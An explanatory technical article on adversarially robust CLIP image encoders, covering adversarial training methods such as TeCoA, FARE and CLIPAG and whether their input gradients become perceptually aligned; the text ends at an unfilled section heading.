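# Perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially robust CLIP image-text encoders

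## What are CLIP, adversarial training and perceptually aligned gradients?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model published by OpenAI in 2021 that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The score is a differentiable function of the pixels, so anyone with the model's weights can compute which way to change each pixel to improve the match. These values form the *input gradient*, which can be displayed as an image. For an ordinary CLIP, as pretrained, this image looks like noise. A robust CLIP has an image encoder that was trained further on adversarially perturbed images, and its input gradient often shows recognizable shapes from what the text describes. Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned gradients*, or PAG.

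*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) includes a figure comparing the gradients of three versions of one CLIP model for the same images and text. The images are some cartoons and photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The ordinary version's gradients had no visible relation to the text and were overlaid with a grid of blocks, which appear because the model's architecture, a vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches. Averaging the model's output over random noise weakened the blocks and brought the gradients somewhat closer to the text. Adversarial fine-tuning brought them closest. These comparisons rely on judging a handful of pictures by eye. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) shows the contrast again across several prompts for CLIP-JEM, a later robust model.

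### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder $\phi$ turns an image $x$ into a vector, and the text encoder $\psi$ turns a text $t$ into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) = \frac{\langle \phi(x), \psi(t)\rangle}{\|\phi(x)\|_2\,\|\psi(t)\|_2}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Their lengths play no role.

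Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (they used $N = 32{,}768$) and computes all $N \times N$ cosines. The loss raises the $N$ cosines of true pairs and lowers the $N^2 - N$ cosines of mismatched ones. This trains the encoders to score a real photo higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, but no part of the loss rewards gradients that look like anything recognizable.

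The same score gives a classifier without any labelled training images. For $K$ classes, one writes a prompt $t_k$ for each, such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds all the prompts, and picks the class whose prompt lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

Radford and colleagues call this *zero-shot* classification, meaning that the model was not fine-tuned on the dataset it classifies. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. The wording of the prompt matters a little. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. A class name alone can be ambiguous, as with "crane", which ImageNet uses for both a bird and a machine.

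Once the prompts are fixed, the text vectors are constants, and CLIP becomes an image classifier with $K$ outputs $f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses this step to apply the standard attacks on image classifiers to CLIP.

### The input gradient

For an image $x$ and a text $t$, the input gradient is

$$g(x,t) = \nabla_x \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t))$$

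The gradient here measures how the score changes as the pixels vary and the network's weights stay fixed, whereas ordinary training differentiates with respect to the weights. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color channels has 150,528 values, and the gradient has one entry for each. A positive entry means that a small increase in that value raises the score. Papers on plain classifiers often apply the same idea to the output for one class, or to the training loss, instead of a cosine.

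A small change $\delta$ to the image alters the score by about $\langle g, \delta\rangle$. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry, which raises the score by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This sum has 150,528 terms, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Following a gradient that looks like noise therefore raises the score very efficiently without making the image look any more like the text.

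### Adversarial examples and budgets

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a limit $\varepsilon$, it is any valid image $z$ with

$$\arg\max_k f_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually state this budget in steps of the 0–255 brightness scale, and Schlarmann and colleagues use 2/255 and 4/255. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. Ganz and Elad use an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 for CLIPAG, which on a 224 × 224 color image is enough to change every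 value by about 1/255.

Both norms stand in for the set of changes that leave a human's answer the same. Ideally the adversary could make exactly those changes, but *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) points out that nobody can define that set rigorously.

CLIP's score is easy to attack in this way. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) paired a natural image with a text and moved every pixel value one small step along the sign of the input gradient. The new image was almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

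Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. With $L$ for the classification loss, $\theta$ for the weights and $\alpha$ for the step size, the $\ell_\infty$ version is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\right)$$

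In words:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back into the budget (the operation $\Pi$). For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

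An *untargeted* attack increases the loss on the true label. A *targeted* attack picks another class, or with CLIP another text, and moves the image toward it. The output looks like the input when the perturbation budget is small, but with a very large budget the same loop can redraw the whole image. Most of the pictures in the PAG literature are made this way.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues checked its results by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, but an attacker who relies on gradients seems unlikely to find them.

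### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization searches for the perturbation of each image that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, for each batch, PGD first perturbs the images with the weights fixed, and then an ordinary training step updates the weights on the perturbed images. This takes more compute than standard training because every step adds several passes through the network.

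*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed images that the model gets right, and *robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right under attack within a stated budget. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two images CLIP places closer to a third, and compared the answers with human ones. An ordinary CLIP agreed with people in 87.2% of cases on clean images but in 0.0% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255, where random guessing would give 50%. After adversarial fine-tuning, agreement was 90.6% on clean images and 74.3% under attack. The small gain on clean images is peculiar to this kind of task; in classification, robust training usually lowers clean accuracy.

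To apply adversarial training to CLIP, one fine-tunes the pretrained image encoder with a chosen loss. TeCoA, FARE and CLIPAG, the methods behind most robust CLIP models in this literature, differ mainly in that loss.

### The discovery in image classifiers

PAG predates CLIP. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of classifiers, one normally and one adversarially, on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photos (CIFAR-10) and a subset of ImageNet. They displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The standard networks' gradients looked very noisy, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features a person would consider relevant. The perturbations allowed in adversarial training were small for the photos, for instance 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10.

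Tsipras and colleagues' other test was to run PGD with a much larger budget than the one used in training. This produced a noisy version of the original picture on a standard network, but on a robust network it produced an image that people could often take for a member of another class. They described these experiments as only exploratory, but most later work on PAG has used one of the two tests.

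The large-budget result suggested that a classifier could be used as an image generator. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this with one adversarially trained ResNet-50 per dataset. To make an image of a given class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to low-resolution photos of that class, drew a blurry sample from it, and ran 60 steps of targeted PGD toward the class. For ImageNet, they allowed the image to move an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 40, compared with a budget of 3 in training. The images were varied and fairly realistic, though the classifier's ImageNet accuracy was only 45%. The same PGD loop filled in missing regions, sharpened small images and turned sketches into animals. It also revealed flaws in what a classifier had learned. A horse-versus-zebra classifier trained under an $\ell_\infty$ budget appeared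 to associate "horse" with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses with it went wrong as a result.

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that perceptually aligned gradients also occur with randomized smoothing, a defense other than adversarial training. Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input.

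All of this work shares a weakness, which is that PAG has no agreed measure. Ganz, Kawar and Elad call it a qualitative trait and test for it by running a large-budget targeted attack and looking at the result. They note that there are countless good ways to make a picture more dog-like, so there is no single correct gradient to compare against. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) use a numerical proxy in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They use a learned measure of visual similarity to compare a model's gradient with the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the distribution of natural images. This proxy can be used to rank models, but it only indirectly measures what people recognize.

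### Multiview augmentation

Before robust CLIP models existed, people who wanted to make pictures with CLIP had to cope with its noisy gradients, and their main remedy was to average over many altered copies of the image. Liu and colleagues write this as a modified score:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(t, x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t))\right]$$

Here $\pi$ produces random variants of $x$ by recoloring, shifting, resizing or partly blanking it out. At each step, one makes copies of the current image, applies new random alterations to each, scores them all against the text, and averages the scores. Differentiating that average back through the alterations gives a single gradient for the original pixels.

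The averaging works because an adversarial pattern must now raise the score on most of the altered copies, which is much harder than raising it on one. A real cat is still a cat after a shift or a change of tint, and CLIP's training data contained images with varied framing and color. Liu and colleagues ran one test with the text "A photo of a cat" and a starting image of a dog. Maximizing the plain score raised it but only slightly recolored the dog, while maximizing the averaged score soon produced a white cat. Both runs steered a pretrained image generator instead of changing pixels freely, so using a generator did not prevent the plain score from rising without a cat appearing.

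Augmentation and robust training both suppress adversarial patterns, and many experiments use them together, which complicates the evidence on robust CLIP. Ganz and Elad (2024) say that CLIPAG relies heavily on multiview augmentation when it makes images from text, and they take this as a sign that its gradients alone are not informative enough. A good image from a robust CLIP with augmentation is therefore weaker evidence for PAG than a single raw gradient or an image made without augmentation.

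### FID, Inception Score and CLIPScore

Work on generated images often uses three automatic scores. The *Inception Score* is based on the output of a standard classifier, the Inception network. It is high when the classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images together cover many classes. It does not compare the images with real ones.

The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) does. It takes the Inception network's internal features for a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each:

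$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. FID ignores the text, and it penalizes a set of attractive cartoons if the reference set consists of photographs.

Inception Score and FID can disagree badly. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier reached an Inception Score of 259.0, better than the 233.1 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, but its FID of 36.0 was much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. They argue that PGD partly inflates the Inception Score because the images it makes are in essence adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks too and so get the confident predictions that the score rewards. FID is therefore the safer measure for images made by following gradients.

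Neither score measures how well an image fits its text, so most papers use *CLIPScore* for that. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed it for judging image captions, and it agreed with human judgments better than earlier metrics, which compare a caption with reference captions written by people. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) restates the formula as $2.5 \times \max(\cos, 0)$, which gives values between 0 and 2.5. Papers on image generation often report the cosine times 100 instead, sometimes under the name CLIPSIM, so their values are around 30. Scores from different CLIP models are not comparable.

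Using CLIP to score captions for a fixed image is much safer than using it to score images produced by an optimizer, because the optimizer can exploit CLIP's weaknesses. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes a method that deliberately exploits them by optimizing images to raise their CLIPScore while preserving their visual quality. On prompts naming famous artworks, the method raised the average score by 42.7%. Converting the optimized images to grayscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals, so a large part of the gain depended on fragile color patterns.

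The usual precaution is to optimize images against one CLIP model and score them with another. Ganz and Elad did this for CLIPAG, scoring its images with a larger, separately trained model. This helps only partly, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

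## How is a CLIP image encoder made adversarially robust?

TeCoA, FARE and CLIPAG all start from a pretrained CLIP, freeze its text encoder $\psi$, and fine-tune its image encoder $\phi$ by adversarial training. Their losses compare $\phi(z)$, the vector of the perturbed image $z$, with different targets. TeCoA uses the text vectors of a fixed list of classes, FARE uses the original encoder's vector for the unperturbed image, and CLIPAG uses the text vector of the image's caption.

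Adversarial training of a plain classifier uses no text. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defenses for models like CLIP, explains that this training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because the image vectors stop matching the text vectors. A recognizable input gradient presumably needs the same match, since it is the derivative of the similarity between an image vector and a text vector. TeCoA, FARE and CLIPAG are all designed to preserve the match. None of their losses includes a term for the gradient's appearance, so any recognizable gradients are a side effect.

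### TeCoA: a fixed list of class names

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, comes from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It treats CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, with one prompt $t_k$ for each of the $K$ classes in the training set, and trains that classifier adversarially on labelled images. For an image with label $y$, the loss at a perturbed version $z$ is the usual cross-entropy:

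$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi, z, y) = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. PGD perturbs the image to lower this probability, and the training step moves $\phi(z)$ back toward the correct prompt and away from the other $K-1$. With ImageNet as the training set, $K$ is 1,000.

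The temperature $\tau$ is a small constant that CLIP learned in pretraining. Schlarmann and colleagues leave it out of the formula for the loss, while *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) includes it. It matters in practice because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without $\tau$ the correct one of 1,000 classes could never reach a probability of 1%.

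Mao and colleagues also tested an alternative to fine-tuning called visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning gave more robustness than visual prompt tuning when the loss included text, but less when it didn't. The robust encoders discussed below were all made by changing the weights.

One of Schlarmann and colleagues' two criticisms of TeCoA is that its loss contains only the text vectors of the training classes. The loss doesn't constrain how an image's similarity to any other text changes, so fine-tuning can heavily distort the embedding with respect to other classes. They attribute TeCoA's drop in accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet to this distortion.

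Schlarmann and colleagues also object that the loss does not constrain the length of the image vectors. Because the cosine ignores length, multiplying each $\phi(x)$ by a different positive factor $\alpha(x)$ leaves the loss unchanged, and fine-tuning may change the lengths arbitrarily. This is a problem for systems such as LLaVA, a language model that takes CLIP's image vectors as input without normalizing their length. Retraining the part that connects CLIP to the language model would fix this, but they see no similarly easy fix for the fixed class list.

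Only the objection about the class list matters for input gradients. Most prompts that people want to draw or visualize, such as "a watercolor of a wedding", are not ImageNet classes, so TeCoA constrains an image's similarity to them only indirectly. Rescaling $\phi(x)$ doesn't change the cosine at any image, so it doesn't change the gradient of the cosine either.

### FARE: the original embedding as the target

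FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) uses neither text nor labels. Schlarmann and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original image encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and train the new encoder to give every perturbed version of an image the vector that the old encoder gave the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

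The clean image is within the perturbation budget, so a low loss also means that the new encoder's embedding $\phi(x)$ is close to the original embedding $\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)$. The new encoder should therefore stay nearly constant in a small region around each clean image. Because the squared distance depends on length as well as direction, the loss also keeps the embeddings' lengths close to the original ones. The new encoder can then replace the original in LLaVA without any other part being retrained.

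Before training, $\phi$ and $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ are identical, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. PGD would never move from there, so it has to start from a random point nearby.

The choice of distance measure seems to matter little. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared $\ell_2$ distance with the $\ell_1$ distance on a smaller model and got almost the same accuracies. They computed the loss only on the encoder's class token, the single summary vector of a vision transformer. LLaVA also uses the individual patch vectors, but adding those to the loss took more memory and brought no improvement.

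To justify leaving the text out, Schlarmann and colleagues prove a bound, their Theorem 3.1. Write $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ for the fine-tuned encoder. For any image $x$ and any text $t$,

$$|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right) \|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

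In words, if fine-tuning moves an image's vector only a little compared with the vector's length, the image's similarity to every possible text changes only a little. This includes texts that played no part in training. The proof has three steps:

1. The text enters the cosine only as a vector of length 1. The difference between the two cosines is therefore at most the distance between the two image vectors after scaling each to length 1.
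2. Take the length of one of the image vectors and divide both vectors by it. The distance between them becomes the original distance divided by that length. One of the two now has the wrong length, and correcting it adds at most the same amount again, by the triangle inequality. This gives the factor of 2.
3. The argument works with either vector's length, so the smaller of the two bounds holds.

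The proof assumes only one thing about the two image vectors, that they are not zero, so the same bound holds if we replace $\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)$ with $\phi_{\text{FT}}(z)$, where $z$ is an attacked image. The distance on the right side is then the one FARE minimizes, so a small enough FARE loss protects zero-shot classification for any list of classes.

"Small enough" is a strict requirement. If an image's vector moves by 10% of its length, the theorem allows the cosine to change by up to 0.2. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) measured an average cosine of only 0.285 between ImageNet images and the prompts for their own classes, so a change of 0.2 could easily reorder the classes. The theorem does not establish whether real FARE models stay close enough to the original, so this has to be measured.

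The theorem also concerns only the score's values, and two functions with nearly the same values everywhere can have very different gradients. This must be true of CLIP and a FARE model if the FARE model is to keep CLIP's scores without its noisy gradients.

### CLIPAG: captions from the web

CLIPAG keeps CLIP's original training task and adds an attack to it. For images $x$ with captions $t$, Ganz and Elad solve

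$$\min_\phi \sum_{(x,t)} \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 1.5} L_{\text{SIM}}(\phi(x + \delta), \psi(t))$$

where $L_{\text{SIM}}$ is a loss that falls as the cosine rises. As in CLIP's pretraining, they compute it over batches. PGD first perturbs the images to lower their similarity to their own captions, and the training step then raises that similarity relative to the mismatched pairs in the batch.

CLIPAG's loss has the same form as TeCoA's, but it uses the other captions in the batch instead of a fixed list of classes. Captions mention scenes, styles and combinations of objects, so they cover far more of the text space than 1,000 class names do. Unlike FARE, CLIPAG has no term that ties the image vectors to their original positions, so its only fixed reference is the text encoder.

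The paper's formula minimizes over the weights of both encoders, but in practice Ganz and Elad froze the text encoder. This saves compute, and they expected it to stabilize training because the pretrained text vectors are already meaningful and give the image encoder a steady target.

Ganz and Elad chose a budget well below those common in robustness research because they wanted aligned gradients more than robustness. An ordinary CLIP is so easy to attack that making it robust might require large changes to its weights. They had far less data and hardware than OpenAI had used, and feared that such changes could cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Earlier work on plain classifiers had found that adversarial training with a low budget can already produce PAG, so they hoped to get the gradients with less damage.

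### The training recipes

The original recipes differ in much more than the loss:

| | TeCoA | FARE | CLIPAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the perturbed image | Text vector of its class | Original vector of the clean image | Text vector of its caption |
| Training data | ImageNet with labels | ImageNet without labels | Image-caption pairs from the web |
| Image encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 |
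| PGD steps | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Budget | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 or 4/255 | $\ell_2$, 1.5 |

ViT stands for vision transformer, B and L mean the "base" and "large" model sizes, and the last number is the side length of each square image patch in pixels.

Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten epochs (passes through the dataset), while Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for two. Schlarmann and colleagues also trained their own TeCoA models on ViT-L/14 with FARE's recipe, so that only the loss differed. They mark the budget with a superscript, so FARE² was trained at 2/255 and TeCoA⁴ at 4/255.

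FARE uses a PGD step size of 1/255, a batch of 128 images and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten PGD steps to compensate for the short training, since two or three are known to be enough in runs of 300 epochs. In tests on ViT-B/32, a learning rate ten times higher made the model more robust on ImageNet but less accurate on clean images from other datasets, so they kept the lower one.

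For CLIPAG, Ganz and Elad combined three caption datasets (SBU, CC3M and CC12M) with 4% of a fourth, LAION-400M, for a total of about 32 million pairs, going by the datasets' nominal sizes. They used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and accumulated gradients over ten smaller batches to reach an effective batch of 40,960 pairs, compared with 32,768 in CLIP's pretraining. CLIPAG needs large batches because it trains the encoder to distinguish each image's caption from the mismatched captions in the batch. FARE can use small batches because it compares each image only with the vector the original encoder gave it.

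Adversarial fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. FARE's two epochs cover about 2.6 million images, and with ten attack steps and one training step per image, that makes about 28 million passes through the encoder. CLIP's pretraining took 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes. FARE therefore needs about 0.2% as many passes, which matches the figure Schlarmann and colleagues give. Cui and colleagues, who ran their main experiments on two RTX 3090 gaming cards, measured about three hours for FARE and four for TeCoA on a ViT-B/32. Ganz and Elad used eight A40 data-center cards for CLIPAG.

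Ganz and Elad also tried other designs in shorter runs and compared the images they could make with each. All of them worked to some degree. ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, led to visual artifacts, and ConvNext, a convolutional network, led to very saturated colors. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 gave images much like those from the $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, though they found the $\ell_2$ images more pleasing. The evidence is only a few pictures and the researchers' taste, but it suggests that the effect does not depend on one architecture or norm.

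The released models are hard to compare because their training recipes differ. FARE and CLIPAG differ in loss, data, model size, norm and budget, so if one has clearer gradients, we can't conclude from that alone that its loss is the reason. The TeCoA and FARE models that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with a shared recipe allow a much cleaner comparison.

### Comparing the budgets

A 224 × 224 color image has $n = 150{,}528$ values. A perturbation that changes every value by the same amount $c$, up or down, has $\ell_2$ length

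$$\|\delta\|_2 = c\sqrt{n} \approx 388\,c$$

on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. CLIPAG's budget of 1.5 therefore allows a change of $1.5/388 \approx 0.0039$ to every value, or about 1/255. Going the other way, a perturbation that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget everywhere has these lengths:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | $\ell_2$ length if every value changes fully |
|---|---|
| 1/255 (original TeCoA) | 1.52 |
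| 2/255 (FARE²) | 3.04 |
| 4/255 (FARE⁴) | 6.09 |

By this measure, CLIPAG's budget is about half of FARE²'s and a quarter of FARE⁴'s, and it almost equals that of the original TeCoA.

The conversion is only a rough guide because the two norms allow different kinds of change, so neither method's training covers all the perturbations that the other's does. An $\ell_2$ attack within CLIPAG's budget that alters only one 32 × 32 patch (3,072 values) can change each value by about 7/255, which exceeds FARE⁴'s budget. Conversely, an attack that changes values by 2/255 stays within CLIPAG's budget only if it changes no more than about a quarter of the image's values.

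PGD's steps also differ between the two norms. For $\ell_2$, PGD divides the gradient by its length and steps along the result instead of using the gradient's sign, so values with larger gradient entries change more. If the perturbation then exceeds the budget, PGD scales all of it down to length $\varepsilon$.

### Newer objectives

TeCoA's loss uses only a narrow selection of text, and FARE's uses none. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to combine the benefits of both.

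Waseda and colleagues began with the attacks used in training. They perturbed 10,000 ImageNet images in several ways and measured how similar the results were to the clean image, to the class prompt and to a detailed caption:

| Attack | Clean image | Class prompt | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| QT-AFT | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

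TeCoA's attack mostly moves the image away from its class prompt. FARE's attack uses no text, yet it reduces the similarity to the caption more than TeCoA's does. The attack in the bottom row comes from Waseda and colleagues' own method, QT-AFT (Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), and reduces the similarity to the caption most.

QT-AFT adds a caption term to FARE's loss. For a batch of images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$ and perturbed versions $z_i$, the loss is

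$$\sum_{i} \left[\|\phi(z_i) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x_i)\|_2^2 - \lambda \log \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z_i), \psi(t_i))/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(\phi(z_i), \psi(t_j))/\tau)}\right]$$

with $\lambda = 10$. The first term is FARE's and the second is close to CLIPAG's. PGD maximizes the sum of the two and training minimizes it. Instead of collecting captions from the web, Waseda and colleagues had another model, InternVL-2.5-8B, describe each ImageNet image in about 50 words, which is roughly as much as CLIP's text encoder can take in.

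Training with class labels instead of captions somewhat lowered average accuracy on other datasets, both on clean images and under attack. Shuffling the captions' words or removing their adjectives and adverbs also reduced robustness slightly. Removing the nouns improved robustness on a texture dataset whose class names are adjectives. The words in the training text therefore seem to influence which visual features become robust. This could affect gradients too, though Waseda and colleagues measured only accuracy.

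*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) presents a related method, SAFT, which changes the attack. A foundation model generates several descriptions of the image, a further step refines them to reduce hallucinated details, and the attack lowers the image's average similarity to these descriptions. This attack has to suppress everything the descriptions mention, while an attack on one class template may leave most of the image's other content unchanged.

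Cui and colleagues scale all vectors to length 1 and define $\Delta r$ as the new encoder's vector for the attacked image minus the original encoder's vector for the clean one. For a text with unit vector $s$, the similarity changes by exactly $s^\top \Delta r$, so movement at right angles to $s$ has no effect on that text's similarity. Theorem 3.1 does not account for this, because it assumes the worst direction.

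FARE penalizes movement in all directions equally. In Cui and colleagues' notation, its penalty (after scaling to length 1) is $\Delta r^\top I\, \Delta r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Two other methods, PMG-AFT and AGFT, instead train the new encoder to reproduce the original model's class probabilities. For small movements, Cui and colleagues show that this amounts to a penalty $\frac{1}{2}\Delta r^\top H_0\, \Delta r$ with

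$$H_0 = \frac{1}{2\tau^2} \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, (s_i - s_j)(s_i - s_j)^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the original model's probability for class $i$. Only directions that separate two of the candidate texts count, and the weight of each pair is the product of their probabilities. If the original model is 99% sure that an image shows a dog, every product is below 0.01, and the penalty does little to preserve even the difference between a dog and a wolf.

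Their own method, TRAG (Textual Response-Aware Guidance), looks for directions that are likely to matter for texts outside the list. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of anchor texts. Cui and colleagues use the 1,000 ImageNet class names.
2. For each anchor $j$, compute the matrix $J_j$ of derivatives of its unit text vector with respect to the embeddings of its $n_j$ tokens. This shows in which directions, and how far, the text vector moves when the input to the text encoder changes slightly.
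3. Turn this into a penalty matrix $W_j = (J_j J_j^\top / n_j)^{1/2}$, which penalizes movement most in the directions where the text vector moves most.
4. For each training image, average the matrices $W_j$, giving more weight to the anchors that the original CLIP considers similar to the image. Rescale the result $M_x$ so that its total penalty equals that of the identity matrix.
5. Train adversarially on $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \Delta r^\top M_x\, \Delta r$, with $\lambda = 15$. The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is TeCoA's for labelled images, or CLIP's contrastive loss for captioned ones.

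This assumes that small changes to the token embeddings of "dog" move the text vector in roughly the same directions as switching to other meaningful texts would. Cui and colleagues tested the assumption by training a version with the identity matrix in the same way and comparing both models' class probabilities with the original CLIP's on 15 datasets. Under attack, TRAG's image vectors moved further from their original positions than the identity version's (a mean squared distance of 0.271 against 0.209), but its class probabilities stayed closer to the original ones (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.995 against 1.127, where 0 means identical). This fits the claim that direction matters as well as distance. On clean images, TRAG's advantage was smaller, and FARE itself came slightly closer to the original probabilities than TRAG.

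Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, question the shared premise that a robust encoder should stay close to the original CLIP. They argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead examine AdvXL, a family of large encoders trained adversarially in the style of CLIP on web-scale image-text pairs and then fine-tuned adversarially on ImageNet. The vectors of such an encoder do not match those of CLIP's text encoder, so Malik and colleagues fitted a linear map from one space to the other. After this step, the AdvXL encoders classified well zero-shot under attack, while encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the image-text pairs, but the AdvXL encoders were also larger and trained on more data, so the comparison does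 not isolate the pairs as the cause.

Smaller projects also train on image-text pairs. AdvFLYP, by Cui and colleagues, fine-tunes on pairs from the web, as CLIPAG does, and adds penalties for moving away from the original model's image vectors and predictions. CLIP-JEM combines adversarial training with an energy-based loss.

These methods all leave the text encoder unchanged. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) made it robust too, with a method called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). LEAF applies FARE's idea to text by training the new encoder to give a sentence with a typo the same vector that the original encoder gave the correct sentence. During training, the attack may make one character edit per sentence. To find a harmful edit quickly, it tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position with the highest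 loss, and then tries 50 random characters there. It may not create new English words, because changing one letter can make the sentence name a different object. Without this rule, the text encoder became more robust, but the model's accuracy on images fell considerably. Each encoder is trained to match its original version's vectors, so the two can be trained separately and then used together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues paired their text encoders with FARE image encoders, including new, larger ones (ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14). The text encoder supplies only a fixed target vector to the input gradient, so LEAF can change which direction in the embedding space the gradient follows but not how the image encoder responds to pixels.

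## Do the input gradients of a robust CLIP become recognizable to people?

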